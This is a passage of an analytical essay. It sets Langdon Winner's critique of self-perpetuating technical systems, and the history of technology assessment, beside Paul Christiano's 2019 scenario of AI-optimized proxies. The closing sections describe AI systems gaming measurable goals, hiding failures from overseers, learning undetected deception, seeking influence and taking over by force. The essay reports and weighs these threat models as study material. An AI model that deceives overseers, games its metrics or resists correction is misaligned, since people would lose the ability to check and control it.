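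Companies can also shape the needs they serve, above all through advertising. Winner refuses to call the resulting needs false. A man who says he absolutely must have an automatic garage door opener really feels that need, though partly because a manufacturer "needed that need to be needed". Winner admits that human needs have always depended on what was available, but claims that the deliberate, planned stimulation of need is much greater than in any earlier period. This is plausible, though he does not measure it.

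In the last pattern, officials discover or create a crisis to justify expansion. Winner says that whenever interest in new weapons faded, the Department of Defense could produce intelligence of a "gap" in precisely the right area. The method works especially well when the military establishments of two countries can each point to the other. He adds that this need not involve lying, since officials may have the only good information and publicise the parts that support growth. Power companies combined this pattern with advertising, spending millions to promote appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning the public about an energy crisis.

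### What does the selecting

Winner often writes as though the systems had wishes of their own. He explains on page 242 that he means large groups of people and machines, "with human beings fully present", and that the behaviour belongs to the group as a whole. In his aerospace example, the nation may not need a new bomber, but the firms need the contract, and Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston need the firms. An engineer wants to keep his job, a mayor wants the payroll, and a senator wants the votes that come with it. Each has a reason to prefer whatever project keeps the organisation running, and none has to believe in a grand plan for technology.

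Projects are therefore selected for protecting an organisation's own operation. Those that use the existing staff, factories and skills find supporters among the many that engineers might propose, while a proposal to close the organisation finds very few. The people involved make every decision, but the existing work largely determines which decisions look sensible to them.

This differs from the police department that keeps whatever lowers its number of reported crimes, because the commanders there are pursuing a single, visible figure. An aerospace company needs contracts, skilled workers, friendly legislators and a good reputation, and no single number sums these up, though growth comes closest. Winner remarks that large systems measure their vitality partly by whether they are growing, and he links the invention of crises to slowing growth. An organisation that judged every project by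 its effect on growth would be optimizing a proxy in the full sense, but most of his examples require only a general wish to survive.

The selection also does not require a controlling centre. Ellul had expected technical organisations to merge until the state ran them all. Winner disagreed, because large organisations that have learned to protect themselves will have the power and the inclination to resist a takeover. He also doubted that technical experts were in charge. Ordinary politicians and voters can see that jobs and the electricity supply are at stake, and they reach the same conclusions as the engineers.

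Winner expected Marxists to reply that a ruling class hides behind all this and makes its own interests look like necessity. He answers on pages 263 and 264 that people in control will take "approximately the same steps" to maintain and expand the technology, whatever their class or motives. A socialist energy minister, for example, also has to keep the electricity supply running. The argument is persuasive about maintenance, but much less so about which power stations to build, where to put them and who should pay. Winner himself cites Lockheed, which paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to secure a market for its aircraft. He comments that the influence is similar in cases without corruption, but the bribes suggest that at least Lockheed thought it mattered who made the decision.

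### What would count against the hypothesis

Winner denies that the five patterns are universal. He says people sometimes choose an end and then find the means to it, and sometimes the two processes mix. He claims only that reverse adaptation will become "an increasingly important way" of deciding what gets done as large systems spread. He suggests a test, working out how much of the federal budget or of annual consumer spending fits each account, but sets it aside as not his present purpose (p. 252).

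The test would be hard to carry out because the same spending can fit both accounts. Money for a space shuttle supports exploration, which many citizens wanted, and also keeps the staff at work. A researcher could look at the order of events. If voters or an independent body asked for a project before the agency proposed it, the ordinary picture fits better. If the agency proposed it first, and support survived after outside experts found no need for it, Winner's account fits better. Because his claim concerns a trend, the researcher would also have to show that the share of projects fitting his account rose over several decades.

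Winner lists the American supersonic airliner (SST) among his examples of organisations looking for work. Boeing wanted to build it, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971, six years before the book appeared. The case supports the claim that firms try to create missions, but suggests they do not always get them. However, Winner predicts support only for purposes that are crucial to the survival of a system that society considers important, and perhaps the airliner was not crucial, since Boeing survived without it. But no vote could disprove his prediction if he decides what was crucial only afterwards.

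His claim about who governs is easier to test. It would count against the claim if new governments with different aims regularly redirected railways, power companies and weapons programmes to serve those aims, or if organisations commonly shrank or closed once they had done their job. Winner does not compare such cases systematically. He took most of his premises from earlier critics of technology and chose examples that illustrate them. These examples show that the patterns exist, but not how common they are.

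Critics have challenged Winner on this lack of evidence. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, reports the complaint that philosophers of technology make testable claims without testing them. He names Winner's book among works that presuppose technological determinism, a view that several sociologists and historians had called empirically inadequate. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker wanted "more realistic models". In their view, engineers, firms and users disagree about what a device is for and how it should work, and the final design could have been different because it depends on how they settle that disagreement.

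Winner's text contains a partial answer. His account includes people at every step, and he offers his theory as a supplement to accounts based on interest groups or class. A dispute over the design of the first telephones is also compatible with reverse adaptation a century later, when everyone depends on a nationwide network. But if groups can also reshape a technology late in its life, his claim that it hardly matters who is in control is hard to defend. In a 1991 article, he in turn accused the sociologists of studying the groups that took part in a design while ignoring those who were shut out or had to live with the consequences. Brey thought this mostly showed that their studies were narrow, not that their method was wrong. The article also doesn't supply the evidence missing from the 1977 book.

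*Technology Out of Control*, a review essay in *Critical Review*, raised a different objection. It credited Winner with bringing out the paradox of whether people or their artifacts control social relations, but argued that his case would apply to any product of human culture, such as language. Nobody designed English, yet it influences what its speakers find easy to say. The essay also denied that people could ever control their culture's evolution in the way he seemed to want.

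The comparison with language is a good objection to the general idea that means shape ends, which is true of almost everything people inherit. It is a weaker objection to the five patterns, because Winner's stronger claims are about organisations with budgets, staff and lobbyists. Unlike a language, such an organisation has a payroll to protect and may advertise a product to pay off the factory that makes it.

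The philosopher Joseph Pitt maintained that people, not technologies, make decisions. Baird replied with the example of the standard QWERTY keyboard, which he disliked but learned to type on in 1970. Offices needed a common layout so that any typist could use any machine, and by then there were too many machines and trained typists for a change to be worth the cost. Baird granted, for the sake of argument, that human decisions drive all of this, but old decisions had still made the alternatives too expensive for anyone deciding later.

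That is a good defence of Winner's view that people can make every decision and still have little room to choose. It does not show that their ends have changed, since Baird used the keyboard for thirty years without coming to think it was good.

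## What Winner thought institutions could do, and what was tried

If old decisions leave so little room for new ones, the obvious remedy is to examine decisions more carefully before making them. Political scientists were already recommending this in the 1970s, and Winner summed up their programme as "empiricism plus renewed diligence" (p. 90). Researchers would study the likely effects of a new technology and publish their findings in time for people whose interests were at stake to organise, so that pluralism could work again.

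### Why Winner doubted the remedy of the day

A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks had set out much of this programme for Congress in a 1969 report, *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice*. The panel wanted the government to support technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects early enough for public decisions to change them. It thought people presumed new technologies harmless because no institution had the job of making, in words Winner quotes, "the strongest possible case against a particular trend". It urged agencies to involve as many parts of society as possible in the work.

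Winner compared this kind of reform to putting "an alarm clock under the pillow". One of his objections was that assessors ask questions that take the technology itself for granted. They predict its effects, put a price on the bad ones and consider who should pay. They might ask how much the public would spend on cars that do not pollute, or whether the noise of a city airport outweighs its convenience. These questions are sensible, but assessors could answer them precisely without asking whether a town should depend on cars.

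He also thought regulators would adopt the assumptions of the systems they regulate. On page 320 he asks whether their efforts will merely put "a more elegant administrative facade" on old practices. For example, a commission that reviews plans for power stations might insist on cleaner chimneys and quieter turbines. But if everyone involved agrees that supply must keep up with demand, no review will end with a decision to build nothing, and the same number of stations will go up.

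This rests on Winner's belief that using a technology at all matters far more than how people use it. That is too strong as a general rule. Two towns may depend equally on cars, but if only one burns leaded petrol, its children will grow up with more lead in their blood. Winner acknowledged that the conventional approach had already influenced major environmental and consumer laws, and he posed the idea of a facade as a question. One way to answer it is to check whether the harm falls after the rules change.

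### Technology as legislation

Winner thought that technology already is legislation, whereas conventional reformers think that it needs legislation (p. 323). A road network or a payroll system determines what people can do, much as a law does, and it binds people who never voted on it. He compares the growth of such systems to a society writing a constitution piece by piece without debate. He says that people now handle technical questions the way the American founders would have handled constitutional ones if they had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787.

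Winner thinks a society should choose its technologies partly for the political life they make possible. He suggests that the people who will use a system, or live with its effects, should help plan, build and control it. He adds that non-experts should be able to understand the system readily, and that people should be able to change it so that it does not leave a permanent mark on their lives. He prefers systems that make people less dependent, because people who cannot live without a system are not free to change it. He also wants to revive an older sense of which means are appropriate, including the ability to refuse something useful.

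The Skolts' snowmobile shows how hard the rules are to apply. It clearly did badly on the dependency rule, but it seemed easy to reverse because a family could sell its snowmobile at any time. The irreversible change was that the reindeer had gone wild, which nobody could have foreseen by inspecting the machine. Judging whether a technology is reversible requires forecasting how people, animals and markets will respond to it, and Winner thought people could seldom rely on such forecasts.

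The rule about dependency also needs exceptions. A diabetic depends completely on insulin and on a manufacturer she cannot supervise, but insulin makes her much freer.

Winner doubts his own proposals. He presents them as things he "could" say, grants that they have "overtones of utopianism and unreality", and suggests that he may be talking nonsense. He argues that existing technologies already take up the available space and resources, and that even people who seriously wanted a different kind of technology would not know how to build it. Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, had recommended a return to small-scale crafts, but Winner replies that the world that supported them has vanished. The counterculture of the 1960s had tried to change society by changing its consciousness. It produced new music and clothes, and managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms, but it left the basic structures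 of life alone.

### Epistemological Luddism

To help people learn how to build technical systems differently, Winner proposed epistemological Luddism, which means disconnecting a system for a time to learn what it does to the people who depend on it. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. Winner thought they were right to ask whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. He did not want anyone to smash machines, and he ruled out acts that would endanger life or safety.

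The procedure starts with a group of people who choose a technology and agree to do without it for a while. Winner suggests the car, the television and the telephone. He expects something like an addict's withdrawal, and wants the participants to record their discomforts, habits and emerging "needs" as "prime data" (p. 332). They use these records to work out how the device had shaped their lives and their relations with one another, then decide whether to take it back and on what terms. Reformers of a school or a factory could do the same by disconnecting one crucial link and studying what happens. Winner thinks the most likely result is chaos, but he prefers visible chaos to hidden chaos.

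Something close to this happened by accident in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres and hundreds of American colleges stopped requiring entrance test scores. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought the requirement back in 2022, after its admissions staff concluded that scores helped them judge whether applicants were ready for its courses. Dartmouth College did the same in 2024. Disconnecting a system can therefore convince the people who run it that it is useful. However, the colleges were assessing the tests' use in admissions, not their effect on teaching, which was Winner's concern.

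Winner thought the most significant version of the method requires no direct action. People can refuse to repair technological systems as they break down. He thought much of what counts as growth was money spent propping up failing systems, and that it might be better to "let dying artifice die" (p. 333). San Francisco did something like this after the 1989 earthquake damaged its Embarcadero Freeway. The city tore the road down instead of rebuilding it, and later opened up the waterfront.

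But Winner's list of systems that cities were struggling to sustain includes water supply, power, sewers and police. A city that lets its sewers fail will make people ill, which conflicts with his promise not to endanger anyone. The richest residents will also find it easiest to leave. The idea suits a freeway, because drivers have other routes, but not a system that people need every day and cannot replace.

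A trial also has to include everyone whose behaviour matters. A single Skolt family that went back to skis would have learned only that one family cannot catch wild reindeer that way. To learn what the snowmobile had done to herding, the whole district would have had to give it up, probably for several winters, until the animals were tame again. That would have required the agreement of the wealthiest herders, who had the most to lose. Winner knew of no epistemological Luddites, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on one occasion. He described his closing suggestions as an attempt to deal with logical problems more than a call to action.

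### What changed in 1986

Winner's next book, the essay collection *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), shifts the emphasis from taking systems apart to deciding what to build. He now distinguishes two ways technologies can be political. Some designs settle a dispute within a community, though another design might have settled it differently. Other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, seem to require a particular kind of authority whoever owns them.

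His tomato harvester belongs to the first kind. University of California researchers developed a machine that picked tomatoes in a single pass and cost more than $50,000. The state had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. In Winner's account, the research suited large growers, who supported it, and each success made the next similar project look sensible. He did not think anyone had plotted the outcome. An assessment of the finished machine would have come too late, because the important choice was which machines a public university should work on.

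Winner's more famous example is weaker. He wrote that Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, had built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the authorities had barred buses from the parkways anyway. If so, an ordinary rule would have kept the buses out whatever the height of the bridges.

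In the 1986 book, Winner also extended his doubts about assessment to the language of risk. People who call something a hazard usually agree that somebody should deal with it, but calling it a risk invites experts to weigh it against the benefits, and any uncertainty in the science becomes a reason to wait. Winner warned critics of industry that they might lose by agreeing to this kind of debate at all.

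### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress put the Academy panel's central idea into practice in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment to give its members early notice of what new technologies might do. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on the office's board. By the time it closed in 1995, the office had about 140 permanent staff, cost some $22 million a year, and had published around 750 reports and papers on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing.

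The office could not stop or change a technology. Its reports normally set out several policy options without recommending one, and members of Congress decided what to do with them. Some reports had an effect. A 1983 study found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress prohibited most private employers from doing so. Other studies questioned whether President Reagan's space-based missile defence system could work, which made the office enemies among the programme's supporters but did not end the programme.

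A new Republican majority defunded the office in 1995 as part of its cuts to Congress's own budget. Critics said it was too slow, since a full study could take two years, and that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Its defenders replied that no other agency did the same work for Congress. The 1972 law remained in force, so Congress could have revived the office at any time by funding it.

Winner would have predicted some of this. The Academy panel had complained that nobody had the job of arguing against a technology, but an office that answered to both parties had to appear neutral and could hardly do that job. It also lacked the protection Winner attributed to large technical systems. An aerospace company can cite the jobs it provides in many congressional districts, while the office had a small staff in Washington and no suppliers or customers to defend it.

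In *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021) criticise the older assessments on grounds similar to Winner's. They say the assessments mainly supplied technical information and missed many social and ethical questions, which made them less useful to decision makers. Kaplan and colleagues were promoting their own method, which involves citizens, so they had a reason to stress the shortcomings of the old one. The lie-detector study also shows that technical information can be enough when legislators already care about the answer and have the power to act on it.

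### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why early notice is hard to give. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

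Winner's joke about barn doors covers only the late half of this dilemma. Collingridge added that acting early is no better, because legislators are likely to regulate the wrong problem, such as the dust raised by early cars. He therefore advised decision makers to assume that they would make mistakes, rather than rely on better forecasting, and to prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct.

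Suppose a power company expects to need 1,000 more megawatts in ten years. It can order one large station that takes ten years to build, or ten small ones that take two years each, ordering one a year as demand grows. If customers start saving electricity in the fourth year, a company building small stations can stop ordering them, but one building the large station has already spent heavily on an unfinished plant and, as Winner observed of such companies, has a strong reason to persuade its customers to use more.

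This is Winner's rule about changeable designs, with a better argument for it. Flexibility has a cost, because ten small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than one large one. A company that pays for flexibility may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, just as a cautious herder lost out to neighbours with snowmobiles, so the public may have to require flexibility from everyone at once.

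The dilemma also applies less well to harms that people could have foreseen. Collingridge assumed real ignorance at the start, while Winner thought that ignorance was often an excuse. The two cases call for different remedies. Congress had an opportunity to try an early remedy with nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

### Nanotechnology and the citizen panels

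On 9 April 2003 Winner testified at a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The transcript, published as the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), contains evidence that the empirical half of the old remedy, research on a technology's effects, was attracting little interest or money. A National Academy of Sciences review had found that the National Science Foundation invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology in 2001, received few and funded none. The reviewing committees included no social scientists. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told the committee that the Environmental Protection Agency's call for research on uses of nanotechnology had drawn more than a hundred responses, while its call for research on environmental effects had drawn only a handful. She guessed that less than one per cent of the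 nearly $1 billion in federal nanotechnology spending went to studying those effects.

Colvin explained that researchers justify their funding by the promise of their work and gain little from finding problems with it. She wanted Congress to reserve a share of the budget for research on harms, as the Human Genome Project had. Winner supported such research but distrusted the professionals who would do it. He observed that bioethicists had a great deal to say but "rarely say 'no'", and he advised Congress against passing a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act".

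His testimony also addressed reverse adaptation. According to the House Committee on Science transcript, he said nanotechnologists had powerful techniques and were looking for purposes that would attract money, such as medicine and weapons. He would have started instead by asking what society needed. He also asked whether it was wise to try applications with irreversible effects. On his weblog, Winner (2003) wrote that he had been the only witness to question the basic rationale for supporting nanotechnology over other national needs.

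Winner asked Congress to set up small panels of ordinary citizens, selected much as courts select juries. They would read documents, question researchers, hear arguments from several sides and write reports with policy advice. He suggested they begin by asking whether military uses would make the country safer and whether industrial uses would create or destroy jobs.

The House adopted a clause on citizen panels on 7 May, Winner reported in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* on his weblog, Technopolis (2003). That month NetFuture (2003), a newsletter on technology and responsibility, printed a message in which he said this had happened "much to everybody's surprise". Over the summer he heard that the Senate had cut the clause, but he later found that most of it had survived. The Senate passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 18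 November, the House followed two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December.

The clause is weaker than Winner's proposal. Public Law 108–153 (2003) requires the nanotechnology programme to hold ongoing public discussions. It lists citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events as possible formats, and lets officials choose among them "as appropriate". Officials could comply by holding only educational events, and the clause does not require anyone to respond to a panel's recommendations. In a January 2004 post on Technopolis, Winner called the clause a small step for American democracy and warned against a "counterfeit" that would consult only experts and special interests.

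The consensus conference came from Denmark, where the parliament's Board of Technology had been convening ordinary citizens since the late 1980s and passing their conclusions to legislators and the press. American researchers adapted the method for participants spread across several time zones. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people at six universities discussed using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities in March 2008. The participants, who each received $500, read a 61-page briefing, met for two weekends and held nine online sessions, including some where they questioned experts.

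All six groups worried about whether regulation was adequate. Some wanted a new agency, and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. Five groups said that public money should go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. This is the kind of judgement about ends that Winner had found missing from the nanotechnologists' plans. Over the month, the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent. The share who believed that most scientists were confident about the benefits rose from 92 to 96 per cent, so the participants had evidently not just adopted what they took to be the experts' opinion.

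The sample was small, and a fall of 16 points amounts to about a dozen people. The participants were volunteers who had answered advertisements, and were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the general population. The forum supports Winner's belief that ordinary citizens can discuss a difficult technology intelligently, but it is weaker evidence of what the whole country would conclude.

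Hamlett and colleagues acknowledge that universities usually ran such forums as research and demonstration projects, outside official policy making. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that most participants saw the exercise as a research project and did not expect it to have much political effect. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, called the forum a proof of concept and thought the public's advice could be better connected to policy making.

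Later panels had better connections to bodies with decisions to make. A network of universities, museums and policy institutes held 40 citizen deliberations in 18 American cities over the following decade, with about 2,100 participants. Kaplan and colleagues, who belong to the network, list among its sponsors NASA, which asked for views on its asteroid programme, and the federal oceans agency. But a planned series on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy was cancelled because of a change of president. The clause was still in the U.S. Code (2018) fifteen years after Congress passed it.

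Britain had a similar experience. In 2005 a jury of 16 members of the public made 23 recommendations on nanotechnology, according to *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement*. The government had begun its own programme of public dialogues a year earlier. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?*, a comparison of ten years of British debate on new technologies, notes that many studies found such events rarely influenced policy or only endorsed an approach officials had already chosen. The review *Public engagement with science* quotes a complaint that relatively few engagement projects have any process for linking citizens' recommendations to decisions.

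Beyond nanotechnology, national citizens' assemblies on climate change also appear to have had limited influence, according to *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from the British research centre CAST. The briefing suggests that governments may struggle to fit the recommendations into their normal procedures, and that policy actors often decide an assembly's format and focus. Taking part can still teach people about the climate and encourage them to live more sustainably.

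Winner's fear of an elegant facade therefore applies to his own remedy. A government can convene a panel and then carry on as before. Participation of this kind solves the problem of interest groups that form too late, because people can speak early enough to matter, but it gives them no way to make anyone act on their views.

### Harms that regulators reversed

Agencies with legal powers have a better record, and leaded petrol is the clearest American case. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers making the compound in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease at Harvard, warned at a government conference the next year that the fuel would endanger the public. A federal committee still found no good grounds for banning it.

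Winner had this kind of foreseeable harm in mind. Officials had a warning while the product was new, yet they let its use spread for half a century. Collingridge used the same case to illustrate how a technology becomes entrenched, because car makers and refiners had designed their engines and fuels around lead.

They still managed to change. From the mid-1970s, new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also limited the lead in leaded petrol, and in 1985 ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent. National health surveys found that Americans' average blood lead level fell 78 per cent, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

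In 1985, economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency showed that the benefits of removing lead from petrol would greatly exceed the cost to refiners. Their calculation helped, although Winner had mocked the habit of settling such questions that way. The fall in blood lead also answers his question about the facade, because Americans went on using petrol and the way they used it made an enormous difference to their health.

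Ozone is an even better case for research. Chlorofluorocarbons, which Midgley had also helped to develop, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these chemicals would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. They have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone to recover by around 2066.

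Researchers had found the danger to the ozone layer before anybody saw the damage, and governments then acted together, so neither Winner's pessimism about research nor Collingridge's dilemma holds in every case. But the repair will take about eighty years in all, and it led many manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments extended the treaty to cover these gases in 2016.

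Both successes involved particular chemicals with workable substitutes, so drivers kept their cars and households kept their refrigerators. This fits Winner's distinction between technologies that cause unwanted side effects and technologies that people have built their lives around. Taking the lead out of petrol did not make suburbs less dependent on cars, and may have made that dependence easier to accept. Winner underestimated how much ordinary regulation could reduce side effects, but the record gives little reason to think it can reduce dependence.

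Regulators also had measures that closely tracked the harm, such as the average level of lead in people's blood. A government has to expose people to less lead to lower that average, whereas a police commander can lower the number of reported crimes by turning victims away.

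## The 2019 scenario of a society steered by what can be measured, and the first objections

Christiano's scenario concerns goals that have no measure as good as blood lead levels. In *What failure looks like*, he assumes that engineers have not solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want, but can still build systems that are very good at raising a given number.

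### What trial and error can do

Christiano's first example is a campaigner who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob and see which ones work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. These methods are suited to any goal that people can easily measure over a short time, but not to helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because that depends on whether her victory would help create the society he wants.

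Suppose a campaign writes 200 messages, sends each one to 1,000 voters, and asks them the next day whom they support. If one message gets 56 per cent support when the average is 50, the campaign can send it to everyone and start testing 200 variations on it. It can run a dozen rounds in a month. But it could test which messages helped people choose well only once per election, and the result would be doubtful, because it would have to wait years to see how its candidate governed, estimate how her opponent would have governed, and ask each voter to compare the two.

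Christiano thinks people can still learn from data when they pursue hard goals, but they have to understand why an action should turn out well before they can tell what the results mean. In his other examples, reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty is easier than increasing their knowledge, and raising the life satisfaction people report is easier than helping them live a good life.

Institutions already favour the easy goal in each pair, and he expects machine learning to strengthen that preference. Even if human reasoning gets no worse, people who argue about what kind of society they want will have less effect on it than systems that have tested millions of ways to get a result.

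### How the proxies come apart

Profit is a proxy for the value a corporation delivers to consumers, and it works fairly well while the easiest way to make money is to sell something people want. Christiano expects corporations eventually to profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. In his scenario, investors who try to use their gains from these corporations to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. For example, an investor who pays to clean up a river might receive reports that the cleanup went very well when the river is still filthy.

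The police will try to reduce complaints and increase how safe citizens say they feel. Eventually they will do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating or coercing people. Legislators will want their laws to appear to address real problems. Eventually they will make it harder for people to perceive problems and tell them ever more convincing stories about where the world is going.

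In the examples about investors, police and legislation, the proxy improves because somebody corrupts the information that people would use to notice the failure. An investor with a flattering report, for instance, has no reason to complain. The example about corporations is mostly different, since a victim of theft knows that her money is gone.

Christiano does not argue for each outcome separately, and the examples depend on one another. A corporation can't keep profiting from theft while the police and courts do their jobs, so the corporate example requires law enforcement and legislation to have failed too. This dependence would make the scenario harder to leave, but it also makes it harder to reach than any single example suggests, because a country with honest courts could stop the corporations early.

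### Why repairs stop working

Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by spotting problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. A mayor who distrusts the number of reported crimes can survey households instead. If the police then pressure residents to give favorable answers, she can hire auditors to repeat some of the interviews. Each repair requires someone to understand how the previous measure failed.

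Christiano expects this work to exceed what people can reason through directly as society becomes more complex. People will then hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable goal of their own. If the mayor's automated auditor earns points for each fraud that officials confirm, it will learn to find frauds that are easy for them to confirm and may miss those they can't understand. In the last stage, large attempts at reform meet resistance from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". This can happen without any coordination among them, because a serious reform would lower many scores at once.

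Christiano doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, many ordinary people will sense it, but their reform movements will be poorly directed. A state that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people will disagree in good faith about whether things are going badly, because people really will be getting richer for a time, and because the goals of the AI systems may look no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

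Part II of the essay describes a different danger. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so increases their influence. That story ends abruptly, in a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover. The systems in Part I pursue only the measures people gave them, although Christiano admits that there is no clear boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing it.

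### Winner's five patterns beside Christiano's examples

Winner described five ways in which large organisations bring their surroundings under control. Several of them resemble what Christiano expected from optimized proxies.

| Winner's pattern | Nearest example in Part I | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Firms control their markets by buying suppliers or dictating terms | Corporations turn to extortion and theft | Loosely: Winner's managers want security, while Christiano's corporations pursue profit |
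| Firms and agencies influence the bodies that regulate them | Corporations capture regulators | Closely |
| An organisation that has achieved its purpose looks for a new mission | None | No match |
| Companies shape the needs they serve | Corporations manipulate consumers | Closely, although Winner refused to call the resulting needs false |
| Officials discover or create a crisis to justify expansion | Police create a false sense of security | Both control information, but with opposite messages |
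| None | Advisers convince investors that their money is having an effect | No match |

In the row about crises, Winner's defence officials raise the alarm because fear brings them a larger budget, while Christiano's police offer false comfort because the city judges them by how safe people feel. If the city instead paid its police for each emergency call, the same optimization would lead them to exaggerate the danger. Christiano's mechanism can therefore produce the pattern Winner describes, but only if the measure rewards it, whereas Winner's explanation requires only that agencies want to survive.

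The resemblance doesn't show that Christiano borrowed from Winner. His essay cites no earlier critic of technology, and Part I thanks only Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum where it appeared, for sharpening the example about persuasion. A forum member called niplav later complained in a review of *What failure looks like* that it lacked links to earlier work. Christiano had said that none of his concerns were new, but niplav could not tell whether he was summarising published texts or ideas familiar to people around him. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that both men were describing large firms and public agencies, whose habits had long been familiar.

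### How slow the failure would be

Christiano calls Part I a "slow-rolling catastrophe", but he qualified this in the comments. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a hypothetical period when AI drives technical change faster than people can follow. He wrote that if somebody has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, it's not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He conceded that Part I was misleading on this point, since the period it describes "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker.

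The researcher Carl Shulman drew out this admission by objecting to the essay's wording. He thought it led readers to imagine a world in which people merely become irrelevant, when AI systems would end up controlling the armies. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. He expected a takeover by force soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier stage because he thought it was the last point at which people could act, and that it would be far too late once robots were killing people.

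"Slow" therefore means that the failure has no single decisive event, and the whole process might take only a year or two. One full study by the Office of Technology Assessment could take about that long, and Lindblom's small steps would be far too slow.

A short period fits awkwardly with some of the essay's details. Reform movements and a long debate among intellectuals about whether life is getting better would both take time. These details make more sense if human control weakens over a decade or more and only the final stage happens quickly.

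### Would people use AI to repair the damage?

Shulman also doubted that the half-broken world of Part I would last long. He thought that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better aligned ones and to reverse things like the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future.

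Christiano did not answer this in the thread, but the commenter SoerenMind did. SoerenMind agreed that the world would eventually reach one extreme or the other, but pointed out that partly aligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan is most plausible if people can check the solutions, but in that case supervising AI is fairly easy anyway, and SoerenMind was less worried about that kind of world.

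In Shulman's Facebook example, much depends on whether people can check the AI system's work. Suppose the system designs a news feed that it predicts will manipulate users less. The company could ask users whether they feel manipulated, but a skilfully manipulative feed would also get good answers. To test the prediction, researchers would need an independent idea of what an unmanipulated person believes. The company would also need a reason to accept fewer clicks, which better AI does not provide.

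Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was optimistic for a related reason. He thought Part I assumed that human reasoning would stay about as powerful as it is now, when AI could also help people reason better. He therefore expected people to solve the problem more or less by default. This is plausible, but people who ask an AI adviser to help them think must be able to tell good help from persuasion, which is the difficulty Christiano began with.

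Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this problem worse, since people in organisations already optimize for whatever is easy to measure. He thought the trouble with goals that are hard to measure was a limitation of current methods, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue them. Christiano replied that much of machine learning does consist of trying many things and repeating what works, or picking the option a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI need not always be better at goals that are easy to measure, and said he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong.

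That reply narrows his claim to a forecast about a family of engineering methods. The forecast would be wrong if engineers found a way to train systems on goals that people cannot score.

Donald Hobson imagined a system that a police department rewards for reducing reported crime. It lengthens the report form, and people quickly notice and correct it. He thought this would have to happen many times before the system found a trick that nobody noticed, and he expected the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism. His example shows that ordinary oversight will catch crude tricks. But each correction removes only a trick that people can see, so a long run of successful corrections may also lead the system to deception that works.

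### Dantzig's vinegar and other doubts

In October 2019, Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous member of the AI Alignment Forum, proposed a sceptical post about Part I. The critique that followed raised three objections but did not claim that any was decisive.
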